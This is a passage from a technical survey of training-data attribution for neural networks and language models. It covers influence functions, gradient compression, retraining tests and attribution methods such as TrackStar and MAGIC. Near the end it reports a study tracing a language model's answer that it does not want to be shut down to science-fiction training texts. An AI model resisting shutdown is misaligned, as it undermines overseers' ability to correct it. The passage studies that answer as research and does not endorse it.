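The inputs and slopes are not independent. Suppose $a$ and $s$ are both 2 at half of the word positions and both 0 at the rest. The average of $a^2s^2$ is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages, 2 and 2, and gets 4. EK-FAC (the E stands for eigenvalue-corrected) keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one with another pass over the data, which gives 8 here. In a small comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the two methods ranked training sentences almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97, and decided that the correction was not worth the extra computation.

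### Compressed gradients and TrackStar

K-FAC shrinks the Hessian but not the gradients. According to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), a single training example's gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. Storing one for every training text is infeasible, and recomputing them for each new question requires another pass over the data. Scoring many questions in a single pass shares this computation among them, but the memory and time still grow with the number of questions.

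The usual solution is random projection, the same compression that TRAK uses. TrackStar, developed by Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies it to the training of a complete language model. TrackStar first divides each part of the gradient by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated, so that a few parameters with outsized gradients do not dominate. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length 1. A training text's score is the dot product of its compressed gradient with that of the test text.

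The curvature correction uses a matrix $R$, built from products of the compressed gradients. TrackStar multiplies each gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ instead of placing $R^{-1}$ between them. This gives the same product before the scaling, and it lets TrackStar process each training text once, store the result and reuse it for any later question. Chang and colleagues also mix gradients from the test questions into $R$, because otherwise the top results tended to be texts worded like the question template.

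Scaling the gradients to length 1 keeps unusual texts with very large gradients from topping every list. But the score then no longer estimates how much the test loss would change. It measures how closely the directions of two gradients agree, so a user can rank texts by it but can't learn the size of any effect.

Chang and colleagues used this method to score all 365 million passages in the training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. The passages contain 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would take about 48 terabytes, compared with 5.8 million terabytes for the full gradients.

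### Memory, time and model size

Greater compression saves storage but loses information. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found that larger compressed gradients gave better scores and looked for a way to store them in less space. A layer's compressed gradient is a table of numbers, and LoRIF approximates it as the product of one column and one row. A 32 by 32 table then needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

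In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 questions, an earlier method called LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96 percent of it spent loading gradients from disk. The approximation cut the total to 11 seconds, and a similar simplification of the curvature matrix cut it to 7. The one-bit method instead keeps a single bit for each number in the compressed gradient. With the same amount of storage, it reproduced reference influence rankings more accurately than the alternatives.

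Some methods save storage without losing information. A layer's gradient is a sum of products $as^\top$, one for each token, so the software in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can store the inputs and slopes instead of the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, this takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. For texts of more than 2,048 tokens, the inputs and slopes would take more space than the full gradient, so the software estimates the resources each form needs and picks the less demanding one for each layer and operation. It ran on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

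| Work | Largest model | Method | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | TrackStar | Full training set of 160 billion tokens |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 70 billion | LoRIF | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
| Quirke and colleagues | 14 billion | EK-FAC | One machine with eight A100 processors |
| Quirke and colleagues | 72 billion | Products of gradients, no Hessian | The same machine |
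| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | Several | 512 texts of 512 tokens, four H200 processors |

The two rows for Bergson show that it could handle a model five times as large on the same machine when the Hessian was left out. Quirke and colleagues explain that the matrices for K-FAC and EK-FAC take many times more memory than the model's parameters, which is why Bergson spreads them over several processors.

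No row combines the largest models with the largest datasets. Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows that a model with 110 billion parameters fits on four processors, but it covered only about 260,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues searched a training set roughly 600,000 times larger. Scoring everything a 110-billion-parameter model learned from would take far more computation than the benchmark did.

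### Ways round the requirements

A developer who controls the training can greatly reduce the computation needed for attribution by training fewer parameters. Koh and Liang did this for their dog and fish classifier when they froze all but the last layer of Inception. For language models, the common technique LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Quirke and colleagues report that attribution on these parameters alone reduces the number of gradient values by orders of magnitude. The scores then cover only what the model learned while the added parameters were trained.

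Another possibility is to compute the gradients in a smaller model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scores documents by the gradients they would produce in a reference language model, using LoRIF's compressed format. The reference model could in principle be much smaller than the model being explained. The computation needed for a gradient grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so substituting a 1-billion-parameter model for a 70-billion-parameter one would reduce it by a factor of about 70.

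However, the scores would describe the substitute, and there is reason to doubt that they apply to the large model. Chang and colleagues found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact in question in larger models. Influcoder's small encoder avoids part of this problem because it learns to imitate the large model's own gradients, but training it requires those gradients.

The behaviour to be explained also needs a gradient, which can be an obstacle. Whether an answer is rude, for example, is a judgment, not a differentiable function of the parameters. The Bergson software works around this by generating several answers to the same prompt and having a language model rate each one for rudeness. It then weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability according to how that answer's rating compares with the rest of the group. The result is a direction in which the model becomes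 ruder, and influence functions can use it in place of the gradient of a test loss. The explanation therefore depends on the language model that rates the answers as well as the model being explained.

### Tuning the model on its own output

DABGO, the method Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) present in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoids computing a gradient for every training text. It instead measures how training on the model's output changes the model's loss on the training texts. DABGO takes a passage the model has generated and makes two altered copies of the model. Ten small training steps make the passage more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. DABGO then computes the loss of every training text under both copies and ranks the texts by the size of the difference.

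The reversal works, at least approximately, because swapping the training and test gradients doesn't change the value of the influence formula, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The reversal is exact for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the test value is 1, one copy of the model moves toward it, from 4 to 3.9, and the other moves away, from 4 to 4.1.

| Training point | Loss at 3.9 | Loss at 4.1 | Difference | Influence on test loss |
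|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.205 | 4.805 | −0.6 | −9 |
| 2 | 1.805 | 2.205 | −0.4 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.605 | −0.2 | −3 |
| 10 | 18.605 | 17.405 | +1.2 | +18 |

The differences equal the influence scores divided by 15. The match is less exact in a language model, because DABGO replaces the Hessian with one number per parameter and takes several steps.

DABGO also drops the sign of the influence. In the table, it would rank the point 10 first without showing that it is the only harmful one. Berdoz and colleagues argue that influence in open-ended text can run in either direction, so they look for any strong connection.

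They tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia summaries and one on literature. For each generated passage, they took one training step on the ten highest-ranked training texts and measured how much the passage's probability changed, up or down. On Wikipedia, the average change was 78 percent for DABGO, 57 percent for keyword search and 9 percent for TrackStar, about the same as for random texts. When they used only the top text, keyword search did better than DABGO. The measure ignores the sign of the change, as DABGO's ranking does, which may favour DABGO. But for four passages from the literature model, retraining without DABGO's top texts also raised the loss more than retraining without the other methods' top texts.

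Berdoz and colleagues' method mainly saves memory. Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the work of computing a gradient, so two passes for losses take less computation than one pass for gradients. But their method has to repeat both passes for every new passage, whereas TrackStar can reuse its stored gradients. Berdoz and colleagues consider two passes impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

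### Cost, permission and principle

Much of what influence functions require is computation. In 2017, Koh and Liang compared the formula with retraining on models of a few thousand parameters, and software can now compute related scores for models with over 100 billion. Scaling up this far requires a series of approximations, so the scores for the largest models are further from the original formula than those for small ones.

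Access to a model's parameters and training data depends on permission, which a company could grant. Without the training data, though, no amount of computation on the finished model can reveal how much a training point mattered, because different training sets can produce the same model. For example, if the model is the mean of its training data, the sets 1, 2, 3, 10 and 4, 4, 4, 4 both produce 4. Removing 10 from the first set lowers the mean to 2, while removing any number from the second changes nothing. Outputs alone also don't determine a model's internal steps, as the two networks for $x_1x_2$ showed.

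The influence-function formula requires derivatives, but the effect of removing a training point can be measured without them. The splits in a decision tree have no derivative with respect to a training point's weight, yet anyone with the data can remove the point, retrain the tree and see which splits change. Datamodels don't need derivatives either. The obstacle for these methods is the computation required for retraining, which is small for boosted trees and prohibitive for a large language model.

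Composition methods inherently require control over training. For example, a hospital that replaces its network with a concept bottleneck model still has no explanation of the old network's diagnoses.

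## Whether influence scores predict the effect of retraining

An influence score estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining, so it can be tested directly by removing the training point, retraining the model and comparing the result with the score. The scores pass this test for simple models, but the results for deep networks conflict. Some critics argue that the scores estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Others argue that this effect is unstable, because training a network twice on the same data gives two different models.

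### The first tests

Koh and Liang began with their logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. The conditions were favourable because the loss was convex and each retraining left out only one of 55,000 images.

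They then tried an image network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. This was the network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86. (Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order.)

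The second test was easier in two ways than predicting the effect of leaving out an arbitrary image. It covered only the images with the largest scores. Koh and Liang also continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the image, instead of retraining from scratch. A network that starts again from random parameters may reach different final parameters.

### Failures in deeper networks

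Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested more networks in a similar way in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They first used measurements of 150 iris flowers to train networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 if training included weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 if it did not. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

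A test on a small image network like Koh and Liang's confirmed that influence scores match the effect of retraining well for the most influential training images. The match was much worse for training images with scores around the 30th percentile. It also varied with the test image, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.92.

The experiments on larger networks used the 40 most influential training images for each of two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. The table shows the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay. CIFAR-10 is the set of small photographs that the datamodels experiments used.

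| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The deepest network has the lowest correlation in three of the four columns and nearly the lowest in the fourth, but each number comes from a single test image. With 40 training images, a correlation of up to about 0.3 can easily arise by chance. Weight decay did not reliably improve the correlation. For the highest-loss photograph in CIFAR-10, training without it raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 for VGG13 and from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18.

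On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. These low correlations don't show whether the scores were wrong, because the extra training could easily have hidden the effect of removing a photograph. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes over *all* the photographs, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million would probably have a much smaller effect.

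### Problems with the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition.

They also criticised the use of Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the effects and ignores their size. A method can therefore order the points well and still be badly wrong about how much each one matters. In one of their examples, an iris network and a digit network both had a correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted changes followed the actual ones well in the first and differed clearly from them in the second.

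Their third criticism is of retraining that starts from the trained parameters. When they retrained the digit network this way, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. Basu and colleagues had compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, but neither study shows which networks it is safe for.

Epifano and colleagues used better statistics in their own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but found a significant correlation only for a small, fully connected network, not for the larger networks. They conclude that there is no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate, because the tests are flawed. For the same reason, the tests provide no evidence that the explanations are accurate.

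### Five sources of the gap

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence estimates and the actual effect of retraining into five parts.

The *warm-start gap* comes from where retraining begins. An influence function describes small movements away from the trained parameters, so it resembles retraining that continues from them (a warm start) more than retraining from the original starting point (a cold start). Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with no penalty on the parameters. It has two training points, (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with answer 2. Training from $w_1=w_2=0$ reaches $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0$, which fits both points exactly.

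If (1, 0) is removed, retraining from a warm start changes nothing, because the parameters still fit the remaining point. The influence function also predicts no change, because the loss on the removed point has a gradient of zero. But retraining from a cold start raises both parameters equally and stops at $w_1=w_2=1$, which also fits the remaining point. The prediction for a new input (0, 1) is then 1 instead of 0. With fewer training points than parameters, many parameter settings can fit the data, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

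The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stops before it reaches a minimum. Suppose that training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at an estimate of 3, short of the mean of 4. Retraining without the 10 until convergence gives 2, a change of −1. This change combines +1 from finishing the training with −2 from removing the 10, and only the −2 measures what the 10 contributed.

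The other two parts are errors in the calculation. *Linearisation error* comes from assuming that the gradients and the Hessian stay the same after the removal, which is why the formula predicts −1.5 instead of −2 for the fully trained mean. *Solver error* comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues measured each of the five parts by how far it moved the models' outputs. For logistic regression, all five were small. For neural networks, the first three dominated, and the two calculation errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for only ten passes over the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

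### The proximal Bregman response function

Because the first three gaps come from differences in what is being estimated, Bae and colleagues defined a new target that leaves them out. If training stopped at parameters $\theta^s$, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) for removing a point $z$ gives the parameters

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1nL(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

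The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the change in the loss on point $i$ when the output changes, minus the change predicted by the slope at the old output. For squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs, so minimising the first term amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the true answers. The second term favours a higher loss on $z$, and the third is the damping penalty.

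The PBRF describes how the model would change if it did worse on a given training point while its parameters and its outputs on the training data stayed close to what they are now.

For the estimate that stopped at 3, the PBRF for removing 10 without damping minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2-\tfrac18(\theta-10)^2$. The minimum is at ⅔, a change of −2.33, while the influence function, calculated at 3, predicts −1.75. Damping of 0.5 changes these figures to −1.40 and −1.17, which are closer to each other but further from −2, the effect of removing 10 from the fully trained mean. Bae and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a digit network, where more damping reduced the linearisation error but increased the proximity gap.

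The next table shows Spearman correlations between influence scores and three possible targets, for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

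These experiments removed 20 training points chosen at random, most of which probably had little effect, so the test was harder than the earlier ones. With so few points, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 can easily arise by chance. The correlations in the first column are therefore no evidence that the scores predict retraining from scratch. Those in the last column show that the scores track the PBRF, though less well for LeNet.

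The match gives people who develop these methods a definite quantity to check their approximations against. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF for this reason. It points out that the Hessian of a modern network may not be invertible, so the original formula may have no unique answer.

The close match between influence scores and the PBRF matters less to someone who wants an explanation. Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF by following the steps of the influence calculation, so the match is not very surprising. They argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need the exact effect of retraining, which is reasonable when a person will check the flagged examples anyway. But a developer may want to know whether a misread photograph would have been classified correctly without a certain training image. A model trained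 without that image might have learned different features from the start, and the PBRF considers only models close to the finished one.

### Removing groups

In 2017, Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group of training points, such as all the patients from one hospital. The simplest approach is to add up the individual scores, but the sum can fall short of the group's effect even if every score is exact, as removing both 3 and 10 from the four-number example showed. The shortfall can be larger when training points duplicate each other.

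Suppose the report's first example had two copies of the point (0, 1) instead of one. Training then gives $w_2=2/3$. Removing one copy lowers $w_2$ to ½, a change of −0.17. Removing both lowers it to 0, a change of −0.67, which is twice the sum of the two individual effects. Removing points one at a time can therefore fail to show how much a group matters, as with the many similar photographs of planes in the datamodels example. For this reason, Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects as an objection to leave-one-out retraining as well as to influence functions.

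Bae and colleagues found that removing more of a digit network's training points sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups by replacing the loss on one point with the sum over the group. It compares the scores with the PBRF instead of with retraining, so a good result would not show whether the scores predict the effect of retraining without the group.

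Removing many points at once has an effect large enough to measure. Park and colleagues evaluated TRAK with a benchmark that relies on this, the linear datamodeling score, which involves retraining on random subsets. They report that 100 to 500 retrained networks are enough for a stable result, and that methods based on influence functions did poorly on standard image and language tasks. However, a random subset seldom leaves out all of a large set of similar examples, so even a method with a high score might fail to predict the effect of removing all of one hospital's patients.

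### Training runs that differ by chance

Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK vary considerably when the data are reshuffled, so a point that looks harmful in one run may look harmless in the next.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They treat training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. They argue that attribution should measure how removing a training point changes that distribution, rather than try to predict the result of a single retraining.

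Suppose that removing a training point raises the average test loss by 0.01, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between a single run with the point and one without it would be almost entirely due to chance. Making the effect twice as large as its standard error would take about 800 runs with the point and 800 without it. One would therefore expect even a perfect estimate of the average effect to correlate only weakly with the results of single retrainings.

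The distribution can also change in ways that the average doesn't show. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should make the outputs vary less, and the outputs did vary less after retraining without those images.

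This reply suits a developer who plans to train again, but it is less helpful to someone who needs an explanation of the model already in use, which is one draw from the distribution. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make this objection in *MAGIC*. They instead fix the randomness by keeping the starting parameters and data order the same, and ask how *this* model would have turned out with different training data. This question has a definite answer because only the training data changes. Repeating the calculation for several runs also gives an estimate of the average effect.

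### Following the training run

The influence formula uses only the final model. Other methods, known as unrolling, follow the effect of a training point through the steps of training.

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step moves the parameters against the gradient of a small batch of training points, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets. Suppose the batch at step $t^*$ contains $z$, and each step adds up the gradients of its batch. Leaving $z$ out of that one step shifts the parameters by $\eta_{t^*}\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$. The next step then starts from a slightly different place, where the gradient differs by roughly the batch's Hessian $H_t$ times the shift. The step therefore multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_tH_t$, and so does every later step. After $T$ steps, the predicted change in the test loss is

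$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*}).$$

*SGD-influence*, a method from 2019, estimates how leaving out a training example shifts the model's parameters by following that shift through the later training steps. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step keeps 90 percent of the shift, so 35 percent is left after 10 steps and less than 1 percent after 50. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, 95 percent is still left after 50 steps.

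The same product explains where the inverse Hessian comes from. If $z$ takes part in every one of $k$ steps, and its gradient, the learning rate $\eta$ and the curvature $h$ all stay constant, its gradient is multiplied in total by

$$\eta\left[1+(1-\eta h)+\dots+(1-\eta h)^{k-1}\right]=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^k}{h}.$$

As the number of steps grows, this approaches $1/h$, the inverse Hessian of the influence formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a general version for SGD that does not need a convex loss. The unrolled effect converges to the influence formula plus a part in directions where the loss is flat, provided the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, training settles into a local minimum, and some further conditions hold. In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the unrolled effect and the influence formula reached about 0.9 late in training.

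Real training often stops much earlier. With a curvature of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the total is 9.5, while the inverse Hessian gives 100. Damping of 0.1 reduces the inverse Hessian's value to 9.1. Damping can therefore approximate a short training run, but only if its size suits the length of the run.

TracIn, which multiplies gradients at saved checkpoints, leaves out the long product, so it measures how much each step on a training point changed the test loss at the time, even if later training undid the change. SOURCE, a 2024 method, approximates the product. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it can use a formula like the one above instead of going through every step.

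### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids these approximations. It gives every training point a weight, then works backward through the entire training run to calculate the derivative of the final test loss with respect to each of these weights. For one prediction, this takes about as much computation as training the model.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data and retrained with the same randomness. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes.

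MAGIC's score is an influence function in the original sense, the rate at which the result of training changes with a point's weight. This derivative predicts the effect of small random removals well, which suggests that the linear approximation was not the main reason for the earlier failures. The usual formula uses only the final model and does not calculate the derivative accurately for a deep network.

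The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because methods designed to predict the average over many runs cannot predict the peculiarities of one run. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, although a developer can often make them smooth. MAGIC may therefore be unusable on a model that has already been trained in the usual way.

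Another drawback is that each new prediction needs its own pass through training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. One pass can return the scores for any weighted sum of test losses, so they compute the scores for a few well-chosen sums and use these to estimate the scores for each prediction. With the same number of passes, their two methods did better than the alternatives on an image network and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

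### Correcting for the optimizer

SGD-influence assumes the model was trained with SGD, but developers train almost all modern language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and sets the step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second.

The difference can be large. At the first step, the two averages amount to the gradient $g$ and its square, so, apart from weight decay, the step is $\eta g/|g|$, which has size $\eta$ however large the gradient is. Suppose the batch has a total gradient of 4, of which one training point contributes 1. Removing that point reduces the gradient to 3 but leaves the first step unchanged, whereas SGD-influence predicts a shift of $\eta$. The removal still changes the running averages, so it affects later steps.

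Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, introduced AdamW-influence, which tracks how removing a training point changes the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. They compared its predictions with retraining that left a point out of one step and kept everything else the same. The table shows Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for three of their four settings.

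| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

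Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but a low learning rate also helped. The 0.842 for GPT-2 comes from its lowest learning rate and the 0.276 for Llama from its highest, so the gap between them is not evidence that the method fails for larger models.

Accuracy falls as the learning rate rises because each step treats the effect of a shift as linear. This adds an error roughly proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the shift. Later steps carry the error forward and add their own, so scores are least accurate for points the model sees early in a long run. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, rankings of points from the last few steps were almost perfect even at the highest learning rate.

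This makes the results for language models less encouraging than they look. Both language models trained for fewer than 100 steps, according to the settings Deng and colleagues list, while training one from scratch takes many thousands. Leaving a point out of one step is also a smaller change than removing it from the training set, because the model may see the point several times during training. At a very low learning rate, the scores are accurate partly because training hardly changes the model.

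### A test that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would first specify whether the scores should predict the behaviour of one particular model or of the training procedure in general. Researchers should retrain from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order in the first case, and retrain many times with different randomness and compare averages in the second. They would use a model trained with AdamW at an ordinary learning rate for the full training run. They would then remove single points with high, middling and low scores, random subsets, and complete groups of similar examples, and compare both the size and the order of the predicted and actual effects.

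When the test concerns averages, it also needs an estimate of the highest correlation a method could reach. If half of the variation in the measured effects comes from chance differences between runs, even a perfect method can reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of one half). Retraining everything a second time and comparing the two sets of results would show what the maximum is.

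Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment comes closest, but it covers only random subsets and smooth training. If influence scores came near the ceiling for both single points and groups, they could support claims about what a model would have done without certain data. If they matched only the PBRF, they would still describe how the finished model responds to small changes, and could help people decide which training points to inspect. If the ceiling were close to zero for single points, no method could predict the result of removing one from an ordinary training run, and only groups or averages over many runs would be worth explaining.

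## Whether influential examples explain what language models do

A user may not know why a language model gave an answer even when the influence scores for it are accurate. Suppose a model writes that it does not want to be shut down, and an influence function predicts exactly how much retraining without the top-ranked training text would change that answer's probability. The model could have copied a passage, imitated the way computers talk in fiction, or combined things it learned from thousands of unrelated texts. To choose between these explanations, the user has to recognise what the top-ranked texts have in common with the answer, and those texts have to account for a fair part of the training data's effect on it.

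The second condition can fail even when every score is correct. If ten texts have an influence of 1,000 each and a million others have an influence of 1 each, the ten rank highest but together account for only about 1 percent of the total influence.

### From shared words to shared themes

The shutdown answer is a real example from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In that paper, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image networks with 300 million parameters.

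For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about the shortage of bishops in America after the Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. These texts shared few words with the answer but had the same theme of wanting to go on living.

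The researchers saw the same shift from words to themes in programming, mathematics and the transfer of knowledge between languages. They concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that answers like this one come from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning.

The example is suggestive, but the reader has to make the connection between a man in a desert and a chatbot. The assistant that gave the answer had gone through fine-tuning, while the researchers computed the influence scores for pretrained models. They could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts with even more influence. A few texts had much higher scores than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many.

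One of their findings was that a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came *before* phrases related to the completion. A text that says "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" should therefore have almost no influence on completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", even though it states the same fact.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) compares how training documents influence answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. Ruis and colleagues computed influences for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, over 2.5 billion tokens of training text. The answer to each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematical problems, a document often had a similar influence on the answers to many questions of the same type,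 and the most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by applying procedures learned from documents that contain similar reasoning, rather than by looking up answers.

A list of influential texts ought to support this kind of conclusion, because it concerns what many texts have in common rather than the single top-ranked text. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that studies like this one don't clearly isolate the property being studied. A text that shows a procedure may score highly because of something else it shares with the question.

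### The word-search baseline

Facts seem to offer an easier test, since anyone can check whether a text states a given fact. Researchers usually compare influence scores with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines use to match words. BM25 adds up a score for each query word that a text contains. Rare words count for more, so a word found in one text out of 10,000 counts about 13 times as much as a word found in half of them. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With a common setting, ten mentions in a text of average length count only about twice as much as one.

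BM25 fails the minimum test of faithfulness because it doesn't use the model, and would return the same texts for a trained network as for one with random weights. Yet Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Chang and colleagues searched for texts that state a given fact, BM25 found them better than TrackStar did. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, and BM25 did better than gradient scores. For Ruis and colleagues' two models, the 500 most influential documents included one supporting the fact in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

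These results could mean that the influence scores are poor. They could also mean that the model learned the fact from texts that don't state it, or don't state it in a useful order. BM25 ignores word order, so it would rank "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" highly whether or not the model had learned anything from it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing where the model learned the fact.

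### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples explain what a language model does. They trained one model on all the data and another on the data without any sentences that had a certain property, to confirm that the full model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether the full model's influence scores identified those sentences.

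They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested four points of English grammar:

- "There" with quantifiers: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

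A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The researchers also tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings of the question. For the facts the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common.

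The influence test used only items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. It ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The last column of the table shows the result for the best of three influence methods, which was K-FAC for grammar and TrackStar for facts.

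| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
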